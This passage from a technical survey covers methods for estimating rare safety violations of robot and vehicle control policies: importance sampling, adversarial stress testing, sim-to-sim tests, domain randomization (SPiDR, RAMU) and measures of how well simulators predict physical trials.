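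4. Find the score that 10% of the new set exceed, and repeat steps 2 and 3 with that level.
5. When the level reaches 2.34, multiply the shares from all the levels.

If six levels each have a share of 10%, the estimate is $0.1^6$, or one in a million. If the 1,000 episodes at each level were independent, the standard error would be 23% of the estimate. Plain testing would need over 18 million episodes to reach that precision. In practice, copies of the same episode resemble each other, so the error is larger. Step 3 also takes many extra simulations.

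*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) notes that splitting handles many random variables better than methods that fit an explicit proposal distribution. But splitting needs intermediate levels between normal operation and failure, and these are missing if a test records only whether the robot fell, or if the policy can go from walking normally to sprinting without warning.

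The estimate can also be biased. According to *Unbiased simulation of rare events in continuous time* (2021), existing implementations for continuous-time processes generally give biased estimates. For example, a simulator that checks the speed only every 0.008 seconds could miss a brief peak between checks.

### Adversarial search for failures

Stanford AI Lab's *black box safety validation* distinguishes three goals: finding any failure, finding the most likely failure, and estimating the probability of failure. Adversarial search, used for the first two, has an optimiser or a second reinforcement learning agent choose disturbances to try to make the policy fail. In *adaptive stress testing*, the search also accounts for how likely the disturbances are, so that it favours plausible failures.

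Finding one failure can take far fewer episodes than estimating the failure rate. Uesato and colleagues drew many starting conditions, ran the policy only from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until the policy failed. On the humanoid task, this typically took 33 episodes, compared with 110,000 for plain testing. The median reduction in episodes over five policies was 3,100-fold. Importance sampling reduced the number needed to estimate the failure rate only 34-fold, because an estimate has to cover all the ways the policy can fail.

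The advantage over plain random testing extends beyond simple controllers. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) tested a commercial self-driving truck system with adaptive stress testing and with a diffusion model that generates failures. Both methods found failures where random testing found none.

One failure disproves the claim that a policy never breaks the limit, and engineers can study it to fix the cause. But the share of search episodes that end in failure is not a violation rate, because the search targets dangerous episodes. A search that finds no failures does not give an upper bound on that rate either. Delecki and colleagues point out that search methods tend to settle on one failure and leave the rest unexplored.

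### Accelerated tests of vehicles and walking robots

The best-known use of importance sampling for automated vehicles is *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023). Feng, Sun and colleagues trained simulated cars to make dangerous manoeuvres around the vehicle under test at selected moments, and to drive like recorded human drivers the rest of the time.

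On a 400-metre stretch of simulated two-lane highway, the vehicle crashed in 0.32% of the accelerated tests. In ordinary simulated traffic, it crashed in 0.000016%, so the unweighted rate was about 20,000 times too high. After weighting, the two estimates agreed. Reaching a 90% confidence interval of plus or minus 30% took about 91,000 tests with the accelerated method and 190 million in ordinary traffic, roughly 2,100 times as many. These figures exclude the simulation used to train the surrounding cars.

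Feng and colleagues checked their estimate against 234 million episodes of ordinary traffic. They also tested a real car among virtual traffic on two test tracks and reached the same precision after 156 and 117 tests. Ordinary traffic would have required more than 20 million tests on each track, so nobody could check the track results the same way.

In *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model*, He, Tian and colleagues (2026) applied importance sampling to a simulated four-legged robot walking over bumps and hollows. They used a neural network to predict which terrain was risky and sampled that terrain more often. From about 120,000 episodes, they estimated that the original policy failed in 3.6 of every 10,000 and an improved one in 1.5. The test of the original policy contained at least 681 failures, compared with about 43 expected in a test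 of the same size without importance sampling.

The same network selected the improved policy's training data, determined when a specially trained backup took over during each episode, and guided this test. If the network fails to detect some type of danger, the improved policy may be poorly trained for it, and the test will rarely include it.

### Unstable weights and missed failures

An unbiased importance sampling estimator can still be badly wrong in almost every test, as a small change to the pushing example shows. Suppose the robot also exceeds the budget in one of every 10,000 episodes without a hard push, perhaps because of an unlucky starting pose. The true violation rate is then two in 10,000. A test of 1,000 episodes includes only about 500 without a hard push, so it has a 95% chance of missing this second type of violation. When it does, the estimate is about half the true rate.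 In the other 5% of tests, a single violation of this type, with a weight of 1.998, raises the estimate to about ten times the true rate.

*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), which applies importance sampling to language models, calls this problem *under-coverage*. It can occur even when the test produces many failures. When Feng and colleagues tried one version of the method, the surrounding cars caused more and more crashes during training, but the weighted crash rate was too low.

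Delecki and colleagues measured such errors on four simulated control systems. They ran each method ten times with 50,000 episodes and compared the results with those from 10 million plain episodes. The table shows the average error and its standard deviation over the ten runs. The cross-entropy method repeatedly refits its proposal to the most dangerous episodes found so far. The new method, SPAIS, adapts the disturbance to the system's current state.

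| System | Failures per 100,000 episodes | Plain testing | Cross-entropy method | SPAIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 2.0 | −39% ± 99 | −54% ± 5 | −4% ± 6 |
| Car at a crosswalk | 5.9 | +15% ± 36 | −22% ± 11 | −2% ± 13 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 2.2 | +30% ± 55 | −18% ± 50 | −5% ± 27 |
| F-16 ground collision avoidance | 6.6 | +39% ± 88 | +63% ± 175 | +6% ± 10 |

The pendulum can fall to the left or to the right, but the cross-entropy method learned to push it in only one direction. It therefore missed about half the failures in every repetition. Its results agreed closely because they were wrong by nearly the same amount each time, so repeating the test would not have revealed the error.

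Unstable weights are easier to detect. The *effective sample size* is the number of equally weighted observations that would be about as informative as the weighted ones:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i W_i\right)^2}{\sum_i W_i^2}.$$

In a separate experiment, He and colleagues tested a physical robot arm in 50 importance-sampled trials, which had an effective sample size of only 12.4. For rare violations, this number is more useful when calculated from the violations alone. In the pushing example, it is 50 if all the violations follow a hard push, but 1.1 if the test includes one violation without a push. The effective sample size cannot reveal a type of violation that never occurred in the test.

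Long episodes make the weights less stable. If each sampled disturbance is 1% less likely under the proposal than in operation, the weight after 1,000 steps is $1/0.99^{1000}$, or about 23,000. Feng et al. limit this growth by changing the traffic only at critical moments. He et al. take a share $\varepsilon$ of their draws from the distribution of conditions in operation, which keeps the weight of each step below $1/\varepsilon$. They used 1% for the walking robot, which gives a limit of 100 per step, so the product over several steps can still be large.

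A standard error or bootstrap interval based on the observed importance weights does not account for failures that did not occur in the test. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) develops an estimator whose error guarantee holds for a finite number of samples.

A simpler safeguard is to run plain episodes as well, as Uesato and colleagues suggest. In the pushing example, 10,000 plain episodes have a 63% chance of including a violation without a hard push. If they include no violations of any kind, the true rate is probably below 0.03%, even if the importance-sampled test missed some violations. Researchers can also try the estimator on a weaker policy that fails often enough for plain testing to estimate its violation rate accurately.

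### Estimates for the simulator's own conditions

All these methods estimate the violation rate for the distribution of conditions $P$ that the researchers put into the simulator. Delecki and colleagues note that this distribution usually comes from real-world data or expert judgment. To model uneven floors, He and colleagues drew bumps and hollows uniformly from a grid of 10,000 combinations of position, width and height, so their failure rates apply to that mixture and not to any particular floor. Feng and colleagues modelled other vehicles and the shape of the road but left out conditions such as the weather.

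If hard pushes actually happen in one episode out of 200 instead of one in 1,000, the walking robot in the original example has a violation rate of five in 10,000, five times the estimate. Researchers can correct the estimate without new simulations by changing the weight of an episode with a hard push to $0.005/0.5 = 0.01$ and recalculating the rate from the same 50 violations. Reporting the rate for several plausible distributions shows how much it depends on the assumed distribution. Reweighting cannot correct errors in the simulated physics, because if the real robot slips after a push that the simulated one withstands, the test contains no violation to reweight.

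## Testing policies under errors in the simulator

Researchers can use a sim-to-sim test to find out how errors in the simulated physics affect a policy before they put any hardware at risk. They train the policy in one simulator and test it in a deliberately different one that stands in for reality.

### Where simulators are wrong

*The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) surveys the differences between simulated and real robots. The table lists the main differences and one way each could affect the walking robot.

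| Source of error | Common simplification | Possible effect on the walking robot |
|---|---|---|
| Contact | Rigid bodies that touch at a few points | A soft foot grips and pushes off harder than expected |
| Friction | One fixed value | The foot slips and the robot speeds up to regain its balance |
| Mass | Values from design files | A lighter leg swings faster under the same torque |
| Motors | Full torque at once | The robot brakes too weakly |
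| Delay | None | The robot keeps accelerating after the policy's command to slow down |
| Sensors | Exact readings or simple random noise | The policy receives a speed reading that is too low |
| Missing effects | No wear, heat or battery drain | The gait changes over weeks of use |

Some of these errors are wrong parameter values, which can be fixed by changing a number, such as lowering the simulated friction from 0.8 to the real value of 0.6. Others are errors in the structure of the model. If the simulator treats the foot as perfectly rigid, no friction value will make it bend. *Physical AI* (2026) recommends identifying the type of error before changing anything, because calibration can correct a late command, but an unmodelled deformation requires a better model.

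Leaving one physical effect out of a simulator can greatly change a policy's performance. In *∇Mimic* (2026), a humanoid policy's score fell from 0.87 to 0.75 when the test simulator allowed the robot's own limbs to collide with each other. *SKooP* (2026) trained a legged robot with motor rotor inertia set to zero, the default in its training simulator, but the same value causes failure in MuJoCo, another widely used simulator.

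Aljalbout and colleagues distinguish the *reality gap*, the difference between the simulated and real environments, from the *performance gap*, the difference in one policy's results between them. A large reality gap can be harmless for a cautious policy. If the real robot moves 10% faster than the simulated one, a policy that walks at 1.5 metres per second in simulation is still far below the limit of 2.34. The survey defines the performance gap as an absolute difference in return. For safety, the sign matters too, so a study should report real cost minus simulated cost.

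### Designing a sim-to-sim test

For the walking robot, a test could work as follows:

1. Measure the physical system. Weigh the robot, drag it across several floors to find the friction, and time the delay between a command and the movement. Suppose friction ranges from 0.6 to 0.8 and delay from 10 to 20 milliseconds.
2. Train within these ranges and test outside them, for example with friction of 0.5 to 0.6 and delays of 20 to 30 milliseconds. Also change something that stayed fixed in training, such as torso mass.
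3. Vary the factors jointly as well as one at a time.
4. Include at least one structural difference, such as another physics engine, a soft foot or a motor that loses torque at high speed.
5. Test the policy from every training run in every condition, and report the cost in each condition as well as the average.

A policy that is robust to one simulator error may not be robust to another, so it is important to test factors that training held fixed. In *Risk-Averse Model Uncertainty for Distributionally Robust Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Queeney and Benosman (2023) tested policies for five tasks on altered versions of the simulated robots. Standard safe reinforcement learning met the cost limit in 51% of the combinations of policy and test condition. Domain randomization raised this to 76% when training had varied the same parameter as the test, such as a walker's torso length, but only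 to 55% when training had varied a different parameter, such as friction.

Changing several conditions at once can reveal failures that changing one at a time misses. A robot may cope with a slippery floor or a slow motor but not with both, because it slips and then corrects too late. *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a library of robust reinforcement learning algorithms, tested two of the strongest under combined changes. Both fell below half their normal score, a larger drop than any single type of change caused. On a locomotion task, delay alone reduced the score by about two-thirds. These scores measure return, so a safety study would need to repeat the comparison with cost.

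Three factors at five levels each give 125 combinations. Testing one policy for 100 episodes in each takes 12.5 million steps, or 37 seconds at CRAX's peak speed. Eight factors would give about 390,000 combinations, so testing a few hundred chosen at random is more practical.

Switching to another physics engine may be too weak a test on its own. In *∇Mimic*, results for the final policies differed by at most 0.001 per seed between two engines because both used the same robot model and collision settings, whereas self-collisions accounted for a loss of 0.12. The structural difference should therefore be in something that could plausibly cause the violation. A new engine can still expose software errors. *Around the World* (2026) replayed one policy for a small four-legged robot in three simulators and found, before the policy reached the hardware, that one simulator handled torques on the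 robot's one-gram lower legs badly. The study also fed the same recorded states through each simulator's observation code to rule out differences in units or ordering.

If a policy does worse in the second simulator, the task may be harder there. *UniLab* (2026) deals with this by training policies in each of two simulators and testing all of them in both for 100 episodes per combination, with the same reward definition for each policy throughout. If a walking policy's cost rises from 15 to 30 in the second simulator, but policies trained there also have a cost of about 30, the rise is little evidence of poor transfer.

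The cause of a change in results is also unclear if a test changes several things at once. *PhySA* (2026) notes that its tests on a different humanoid changed both the simulation engine and the robot's body, so their effects can't be separated. In *Pose-Agnostic Robotic Functional Grasping via Observation-Action Canonicalization* (2026), the second simulator had simplified collision shapes and a standardised lifting movement. The test therefore covers how the policy approaches and touches a mug but not how it lifts one.

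Researchers should also confirm an effect in the original simulator before testing whether it transfers. In *PhySA*, one training run reduced joint acceleration by 59.5%, but the average reduction was 7.2% across three replications in the same simulator and 2.2% across three runs in another simulator. Without the replications, the drop from 59.5% to 2.2% would have looked like a failure to transfer.

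### Reporting cost across conditions

Averaging over test conditions can hide the dangerous ones, just as averaging over episodes or runs can. A plot of cost against friction and delay would show where the policy fails, and readers could compare those conditions with their own robot's.

The highest cost measured across many conditions tends to be an overestimate, as does the score of the best configuration found in tuning. Rerunning the worst few conditions with new episodes removes this bias.

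The share of conditions in which a policy is safe is useful for comparing methods tested on the same conditions. It is not the probability that the policy will be safe on the real robot, because it depends on how widely the researchers varied the conditions, and almost any policy will fail somewhere if the range is wide enough.

### Domain randomization and the risk it hides

Domain randomization draws the physical parameters $\xi$ of each simulated version, such as its friction and mass, from a distribution $\mu$ that the researchers choose. With a safety constraint, the problem becomes

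$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim\mu}\big[J_{\xi}(\pi)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim\mu}\big[C_{\xi}(\pi)\big] \le d ,$$

where $J_\xi$ and $C_\xi$ are the policy's expected return and cost in version $\xi$.

This constraint limits only the average cost over versions. Suppose two friction levels are equally likely, and a policy has a cost of 5 on the high-friction floor and 40 on the slippery one. The average is 22.5, which meets the budget of 25, but a robot on the slippery floor exceeds the budget in a typical episode. Checking the budget separately for each friction level would reveal the problem.

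Domain randomization can also fail when every simulated version has the same error. In an example from As and colleagues, a policy has two actions. In every version of the simulator, the bolder action leads to a rewarding but costly state with a probability of 55%, and the cautious action with a probability of 50%. The budget allows 55%, so training picks the bolder action. In reality, the probabilities are 60% and 55%, so only the cautious action is safe. Averaging over the versions doesn't cause this failure, because they all agree. The same failure can occur however small the error is, since a policy trained for reward tends to use the whole budget.

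Widening the training ranges does not always help. As and colleagues trained a simulated race car with increasingly wide ranges for its throttle parameter, from 0.4–0.6 up to 0.1–0.9. The car exceeded the cost limit in the test simulator every time. The training simulator left out the forces between tyres and ground, which no throttle setting can reproduce.

Training can also vary the simulator's structure. *PaletteSim* (2026) trained a humanoid on contact behaviour learned from several physics engines. On the real robot, the resulting policy's average error in following a path was 25.9% lower than that of a policy trained in a single engine. The comparison involved one policy of each kind and did not measure safety, but it suggests that structural variety is worth testing in safe reinforcement learning.

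### SPiDR's bound and penalty

SPiDR, the method of As and colleagues, adds a safety margin to domain randomization. The margin comes from the bound on real cost described earlier:

$$C_{\text{real}}(\pi) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\big[C_{\xi}(\pi)\big] \;+\; \frac{\gamma L}{1-\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}\big[D_{\xi}(s,a)\big] .$$

The first term on the right is the average simulated cost. $D_\xi(s,a)$ is the distance between the simulated and real distributions of the next state after action $a$ in state $s$. This distance is averaged over the versions and the situations the policy meets in simulation. $L$ limits how quickly expected future cost can change with the state, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, which gives later costs less weight.

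Small errors at each step can add up to a large margin. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the fraction $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ is 99. If $L$ is 10 and the average mismatch is 0.01, the second term is 9.9, so the simulated cost has to be at most 15.1 to guarantee a real cost of at most 25.

Nobody can calculate the mismatch without data from the real system, so SPiDR estimates it from disagreement among simulators. Training works as follows:

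1. At each step, simulate the chosen action from the same state in $n$ versions of the simulator.
2. Calculate the variance of each component of the next state across the versions, and add these variances to get $v(s,a)$.
3. Replace the cost $c(s,a)$ with $c(s,a) + \lambda\, v(s,a)$, where $\lambda$ is the penalty weight.
4. Train with any constrained algorithm, using the new cost and the original budget.

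For example, four versions of the walking robot predict next speeds of 2.1, 2.2, 2.4 and 2.5 metres per second. The variance is 0.025, so with $\lambda = 10$ the penalty adds 0.25 to the step's cost. After 100 such steps, the policy has used its whole budget of 25, even if the robot has never exceeded the speed limit. The policy therefore learns to avoid movements whose outcome depends heavily on the uncertain parameters.

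As and colleagues prove that the resulting policy is safe on the real system if the penalty is at least as large as the mismatch term. The guarantee depends on several assumptions:

- Some policy can meet the budget with the penalty included.
- Expected future cost changes gradually with the state.
- The real system behaves much like the average of the simulated versions, and no version is far from that average.
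- The set of possible states is bounded, and the versions never agree completely.

Researchers cannot use simulated data to check the similarity to the real system. If every version has a rigid foot, they may all predict the same wrong landing, and the penalty will be small where it should be large. More versions reduce the sampling error in the estimate but not this shared error. A cost that jumps from 0 to 1 at a speed limit also conflicts with the assumption of gradual change. The paper's quadruped experiment has a cost of this kind, so the theorem does not cover its success.

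### SPiDR in simulation

As and colleagues ran six sim-to-sim tasks with five training seeds each. Five of the test simulators changed parameters that training had held fixed, and the sixth had a different model of the car.

| Task | What adds cost | Difference in the test simulator |
|---|---|---|
| PointGoal2 | Hazard zones, hitting objects | Joint damping and mass |
| CartpoleSwingup | Cart position | Pole length |
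| QuadrupedRun | Joint positions | Torso density, friction, turning strength |
| HumanoidWalk | Joint positions | Friction, knee strength |
| WalkerWalk | Joint speeds | Torso length |
| RaceCar | Collisions, leaving the arena | Tyre forces and detailed motor behaviour |

SPiDR's average cost was within the limit on all six tasks. Plain domain randomization and training in a single version of the simulator both exceeded it on all six. On RaceCar, the only task with a structural difference, SPiDR was the only method within the limit, so disagreement over parameters can sometimes protect against structural errors too. But with only five seeds per task, even if all five policies were safe, up to 45% of new runs could produce an unsafe one.

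On three tasks, the method kept cost within the limit when it used eight or more versions per step, and training with up to 32 took only slightly longer than ordinary domain randomization.

### SPiDR on a race car and a quadruped

As and colleagues then took policies trained entirely in simulation and tested them on two physical robots. A remote-controlled race car had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles or leaving its arena. A four-legged robot, the Unitree Go1, had to follow speed and turning commands without moving any joint beyond 75% of its angle limit. Each policy had five trials on the car and ten on the Go1.

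On both robots, domain randomization met the cost limit in simulation but greatly exceeded it in reality, while SPiDR met the limit in both settings. The car trained with SPiDR also did better at the task because it drove more slowly and overshot the goal less often. The quadruped result held when PPO replaced SAC as the training algorithm.

A simpler remedy is to train with a stricter budget. As and colleagues trained the car with budgets of 7.5 and 0. Real cost fell but stayed above the limit, and the algorithm could not satisfy the constraint with a budget of 0. Lowering the budget also penalises all situations equally, including those the simulator models well.

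SPiDR's penalty weight came partly from trials on the real system. The paper recommends starting with a large weight and lowering it during these trials until the measured cost is close to the budget. The first trial can be safe if the initial weight is large enough, but choosing that weight takes prior knowledge of the simulator's accuracy. A fair comparison would give every method the same number of real trials for tuning.

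### RAMU and other robust baselines

Queeney and Benosman's method, RAMU, trains in a single simulator and models possible errors in it. After each step, it increases or decreases the observed change in state by random amounts of up to 20%. If the walking robot speeds up from 2.20 to 2.30 metres per second, the modelled next speeds range from 2.28 to 2.32. RAMU then estimates the future cost from five such states and gives the worst ones more weight.

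RAMU met the cost limit in 80% of the test combinations described earlier, compared with 51% for standard safe reinforcement learning. A version that weighted the five states equally reached 74%, so most of the gain came from considering altered states rather than from how they were weighted. Adversarial training, which sometimes gave control to a second policy trained to raise the cost, reached 82%. *Optimal Transport Perturbations for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Robustness Guarantees* (2023) reports that a method that plans for the worst-case model of the system reached 87%, with slightly lower rewards than RAMU.

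On the physical quadruped, RAMU followed the commands in 12% of trials and fell in the rest, while SPiDR succeeded in every trial. However, RAMU was run with its default settings and without domain randomization. As and colleagues suggest that combining RAMU with domain randomization might work better, and a study that uses RAMU as a baseline should test this combination.

Recent comparisons are often hard to interpret because the baselines differ in more than one way. When Chen and colleagues trained a robot arm to open a drawer, SPiDR and domain randomization both reached about 99.6% performance, but 84% of SPiDR's episodes were within the budget for joint limits, compared with none for domain randomization. The domain randomization baseline ignored cost during training, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of SPiDR's penalty. The library's two robust safe methods were tested on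 only two tasks, and most of its 273 test configurations covered other algorithms.

Mukhopadhyay, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, limit the highest cost at any step, instead of the total cost, under uncertain physics. Their tests varied only gravity. For a cart balancing a pole, the random changes had a standard deviation of 0.5 in training and 2.0 in the test, so the test went well beyond the training conditions. For the HalfCheetah robot, the standard deviation was 2.0 in training and 1.5 in the test, so the test was milder than training. The baselines trained with normal gravity, so some of the new method's advantage may come from training with varied gravity.

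### What the choice of stand-in leaves open

In every sim-to-sim test, the experimenter decides how the test simulator differs from the training simulator. SPiDR's success on WalkerWalk is evidence that its policies tolerate changes in torso length, but it doesn't show whether they can handle worn gears or a soft floor. The designer's curse applies here too, since a researcher may unintentionally choose errors that the new method handles well. Having a colleague choose the test simulator and hide its details from the researcher until training ends reduces this bias.

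Choosing the simulator with the smallest prediction error is unreliable. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) compared neural networks that predict how a four-legged robot moves. Some networks had smaller errors one and eight steps ahead, yet policies trained in them walked worse in a separate physics model. Small errors at the moment a foot lands may matter more than larger errors at other times.

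A failed test is usually more informative than a passed one. If the walking robot exceeds its budget at a friction level that researchers have measured on real floors, they have good reason to keep it off those floors. If it passes in several simulators, the remaining risk comes from errors that all the simulators share, which only data from the physical robot can reveal.

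## Measuring how well simulation predicts physical trials

A few dozen physical trials can show whether a simulator's errors matter for the policies in a study, provided the trials test predictions the researchers made beforehand. If the researchers adjust the simulator after watching the robot, it will agree with those trials, but that agreement is little evidence that it will predict new ones.

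### Running the physical trials

Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024), in *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, recommend a procedure for comparing policies on physical robots. With simulator predictions added, it could work as follows for the walking robot:

1. Write down what counts as a violation, for example "forward speed above 2.34 metres per second, measured by the cameras on the wall". Define falls and emergency stops separately.
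2. Choose the starting conditions, such as ten combinations of floor and pose, and mark the foot positions on the floor.
3. Simulate every policy from every starting condition. Save the predicted costs and the simulator's settings in a dated file that nobody can edit.
4. Run all the policies from one starting condition, in random order, before moving on to the next.
5. Have somebody who did not train the policies score the trials, without knowing which policy is running.
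6. Compare the measured costs with the saved predictions. If the robot started in a slightly different pose than planned, simulate that pose too, but change nothing else.

Vague definitions of success lead to inconsistent scores. Kress-Gazit and colleagues describe a trial in which a robot poured ice into a sink and then tipped the cup over on the table. Of the three researchers watching, two considered the trial a failure and one a success. The team therefore suggests that the designer of the behaviour write the criteria and somebody else apply them, because this exposes gaps in the wording.

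Starting conditions can affect success rates more than the choice of policy does. Two shirt-folding policies succeeded in 72% and 80% of trials, but both always succeeded from three of the five starting positions and mostly failed from a fourth. Testing one policy mainly from the easy positions and the other mainly from the hard ones would have produced a large, misleading difference in their success rates.

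Repeating the same starting conditions also reveals changes in the laboratory. One of these policies had succeeded in 13 of 20 trials from four positions. After somebody reorganised the laboratory, it failed in all eight trials from those positions. If policies are tested on different days, such a change looks like a difference between policies, so Kress-Gazit and colleagues recommend alternating policies within a session.

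The assessor also needs a list of questions that covers more than whether the policy succeeded. In a pancake-flipping test, one policy succeeded in 11 of 17 trials but collided with something in two of them. Another succeeded in only four of 23 and never collided. For the walking robot, the assessor could record how far the top speed was from the limit. Top speeds of 2.33 and 1.50 metres per second both give a cost of 0, but 2.33 is very close to the limit.

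The instrument used to measure physical trials should also be tested. Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019), in *Sim2Real Predictivity*, compared a wheeled robot's estimated position with a tape measure 45 times. Laser tracking was wrong by about 7 centimetres, while the robot's wheel and motion sensors were wrong by about 40. A trial succeeded if the robot stopped within 20 centimetres of the goal, so the wheel and motion sensors were too inaccurate to determine success. The walking robot's onboard speed estimate is also a poor choice, because if it is too low, it may both cause the speeding and hide it.

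### Comparing two policies on hardware

*Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) notes that researchers typically compare manipulation policies over only 20 to 30 real trials, too few for significant conclusions. It describes later work that uses blind, alternating trials and networks of evaluators who compare policies in pairs. Sequential tests reduce the number of trials further.

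The betting method described earlier for test episodes suits physical trials well because each one is expensive. Suppose a trial of the walking robot scores 1 if the robot crosses the room within its cost budget and 0 otherwise. Each pair consists of one trial of the new policy and one of the old. With a bet size of 0.5, the stake grows by half when only the new policy passes, halves when only the old one passes, and otherwise stays the same. If the old policy never passes alone, the stake reaches 20 after eight pairs in which only the new policy passes. If the true pass rates are 90% for the new policy and 60% for the old, reaching 20 takes roughly 30 pairs. The team should randomize the order within each pair and finish a pair before stopping.

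### Measures of agreement

Suppose the researchers test $K$ policies. Let $S_i$ be the mean cost of policy $i$ in simulation and $R_i$ its mean cost in the physical trials. The simplest measure of agreement is the bias:

$$b = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}(R_i - S_i).$$

A positive bias means that the simulator makes policies look safer than they are. But errors in opposite directions cancel. If four policies have simulated costs of 10, 20, 30 and 40 and real costs of 40, 30, 20 and 10, the bias is 0 even though the simulator ranks the policies backwards. Researchers should therefore also report the difference between real and simulated cost for each policy.

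The Pearson correlation $r$ measures how closely the points $(S_i, R_i)$ follow a rising straight line, regardless of where that line is. If four policies have simulated costs of 5, 10, 15 and 20 and real costs of 20, 30, 40 and 50, the correlation is 1. All four meet the budget of 25 in simulation, but only one meets it in reality.

The correlation also depends on which policies the researchers include. Three policies with simulated costs of 10, 15 and 20 and real costs of 20, 15 and 10 have a correlation of −1. Adding a sprinting policy with a cost of 600 in both settings raises the correlation above 0.999, although the simulator still ranks the three useful policies in reverse order.

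Spearman's rank correlation replaces each cost by its rank, so one extreme policy has less influence. However, it penalises any swap of two neighbouring policies equally, no matter how much their costs differ. Suppose three policies have real costs of 10, 12 and 60. A simulator that swaps the first two has a rank correlation of 0.5, and so does one that swaps the last two, which is a much worse mistake.

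Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, propose the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV) to separate such cases:

$$\mathrm{MMRV} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\max_{j}\; |R_i - R_j|\;\mathbf{1}\big[(S_i < S_j) \ne (R_i < R_j)\big].$$

For each policy, this metric considers the other policies that the simulator ranks in the wrong order relative to it and takes the largest difference in physical trials. It then averages these differences over all policies. The result is 1.3 for the harmless swap above and 32 for the serious one. Li and colleagues use the metric for success rates, where it ranges from 0 to 1. Like the two correlations, it does not detect a simulator that makes every policy look safer by the same amount.

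The most direct measure for a safety decision is the number of false passes, which are policies that meet the budget in simulation but exceed it in reality. The example with a perfect correlation has three false passes.

### Navigation robots and SIMPLER

Kadian and colleagues were early to measure how well a simulator predicts real performance. They trained nine navigation policies by reinforcement learning, scanned a room with three arrangements of obstacles, and tested the policies on the same routes in the room and in its virtual copy. The 405 physical runs took about 40 hours. Their *sim-to-real correlation coefficient* is the Pearson correlation between simulated and real performance across policies.

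The coefficient for success rate was only 0.18. Almost every policy succeeded nearly every time in simulation, while real success rates varied widely. One cause was that the simulated robot slid along a wall after hitting it, but the physical robot stopped on contact. The policies had learned to take shortcuts by sliding.

Kadian and colleagues then tried the simulator with and without sliding and with 11 levels of random movement error. The best setting, with no sliding and no movement error, raised the coefficient to 0.844. When policies were ranked by a measure that combines success with path length, the number of pairs in the wrong order fell from nine to five out of 36.

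This improvement is probably overstated, because the same physical runs were used to choose the setting and to score it. A fair test would have needed new physical runs after the tuning. The estimate is also imprecise because it comes from only nine policies, and a standard approximation puts the 95% interval for 0.844 at about 0.41 to 0.97. *What do we learn from a large-scale study of pre-trained visual representations* (2023) used the same coefficient and also found that predictions improved when the simulation matched the real set-up more closely.

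Li and colleagues built SIMPLER, a simulator for testing robot arm policies that learned from real demonstrations. It places real photographs behind the simulated objects and adjusts the simulated arm until it follows recorded movements. On three groups of tasks with six policies, simulated and real success rates had an average correlation of 0.924 and an average MMRV of 0.056. Ranking the policies by how well they predicted recorded human actions takes less work but gave a correlation of 0.308.

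SIMPLER predicted real performance much less well for newer policies. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compared three simulators on five policies that follow instructions in everyday language, using 1,115 real trials. The average rank correlation between simulated and real results was 0.40 for SIMPLER, 0.58 for VLA-Arena and 0.70 for REALM. The tasks and the robot differed from those in the original SIMPLER study, so that study's result may still be correct, but a simulator's high correlation in one study may not carry over to another.

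Agreement also varied with the test conditions. VLA-Arena's rank correlation was 1.0 when the researchers reworded the instructions and 0 when they changed the lighting or blurred the images. With only five policies, these figures are noisy, because a random ranking has a correlation of 0.7 or more about 12% of the time.

Training the policies briefly on simulated examples before the test raised REALM's average to 0.875. Ten examples per task worked best. With 20, the simulated results were a worse guide to which changes in conditions hurt the policies most.

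### Results in 2025 and 2026

Researchers now also use learned video simulators, which are neural networks that generate the next camera images from the current ones and the robot's next action. A person or another model then judges from the video whether the task succeeded.

Quevedo, Liang and Yang (2025) found in *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model* that an early version preserved the ranking of policies but simulated contact between the robot and objects poorly. Later versions appear in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Google DeepMind, 2025), *RoboWorld* (Jeon, Ye and colleagues, 2026) and *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026). The table compares them with two recent conventional simulators, from *MolmoSpaces* (2026) and *X2Real* (2026).

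| Study | Simulator | What it compares | Agreement with real success |
|---|---|---|---|
| *MolmoSpaces* | Conventional | Policies on picking tasks | Pearson 0.96, Spearman 0.98 |
| *X2Real* | Conventional | One policy across tasks | Pearson 0.96 on general manipulation, 0.74 on all tasks |
| *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* | Video | Eight policies | Accurate ranking, but predicted success rates too low |
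| Jeon and colleagues | Video | Eight policies | Pearson 0.989, Spearman 0.970 |
| *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* | Video | Six policies | Pearson 0.983, MMRV 0.002 |

These correlations are too high to be luck. Even with eight policies, the 95% interval for the correlation of 0.989 is about 0.94 to 1.00. Some of the tests are easier than others, though. In *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations*, the simulator received each policy's whole sequence of actions in advance, so the policy could not react to errors in the video. Jeon and colleagues used a stricter test, in which the policy responded to every generated image.

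The scoring method also affects the result. Jeon and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.970 when they gave partial credit for progress before the video went wrong, but it fell to 0.922 when they scored only success or failure. Partial credit is sensible for measuring skill, but a safety study cannot use it in the same way because a collision may come after the video becomes unreliable.

Similar success rates in simulation and reality do not mean that the robot behaves the same way in both. In *X2Real*, a policy put a spoon into a bowl in 100% of real trials and 80% of simulated ones, but moved differently in the two settings. It also matters what the simulator is compared with. *RoboScape* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.953 between its video simulator and another simulator, not a physical robot.

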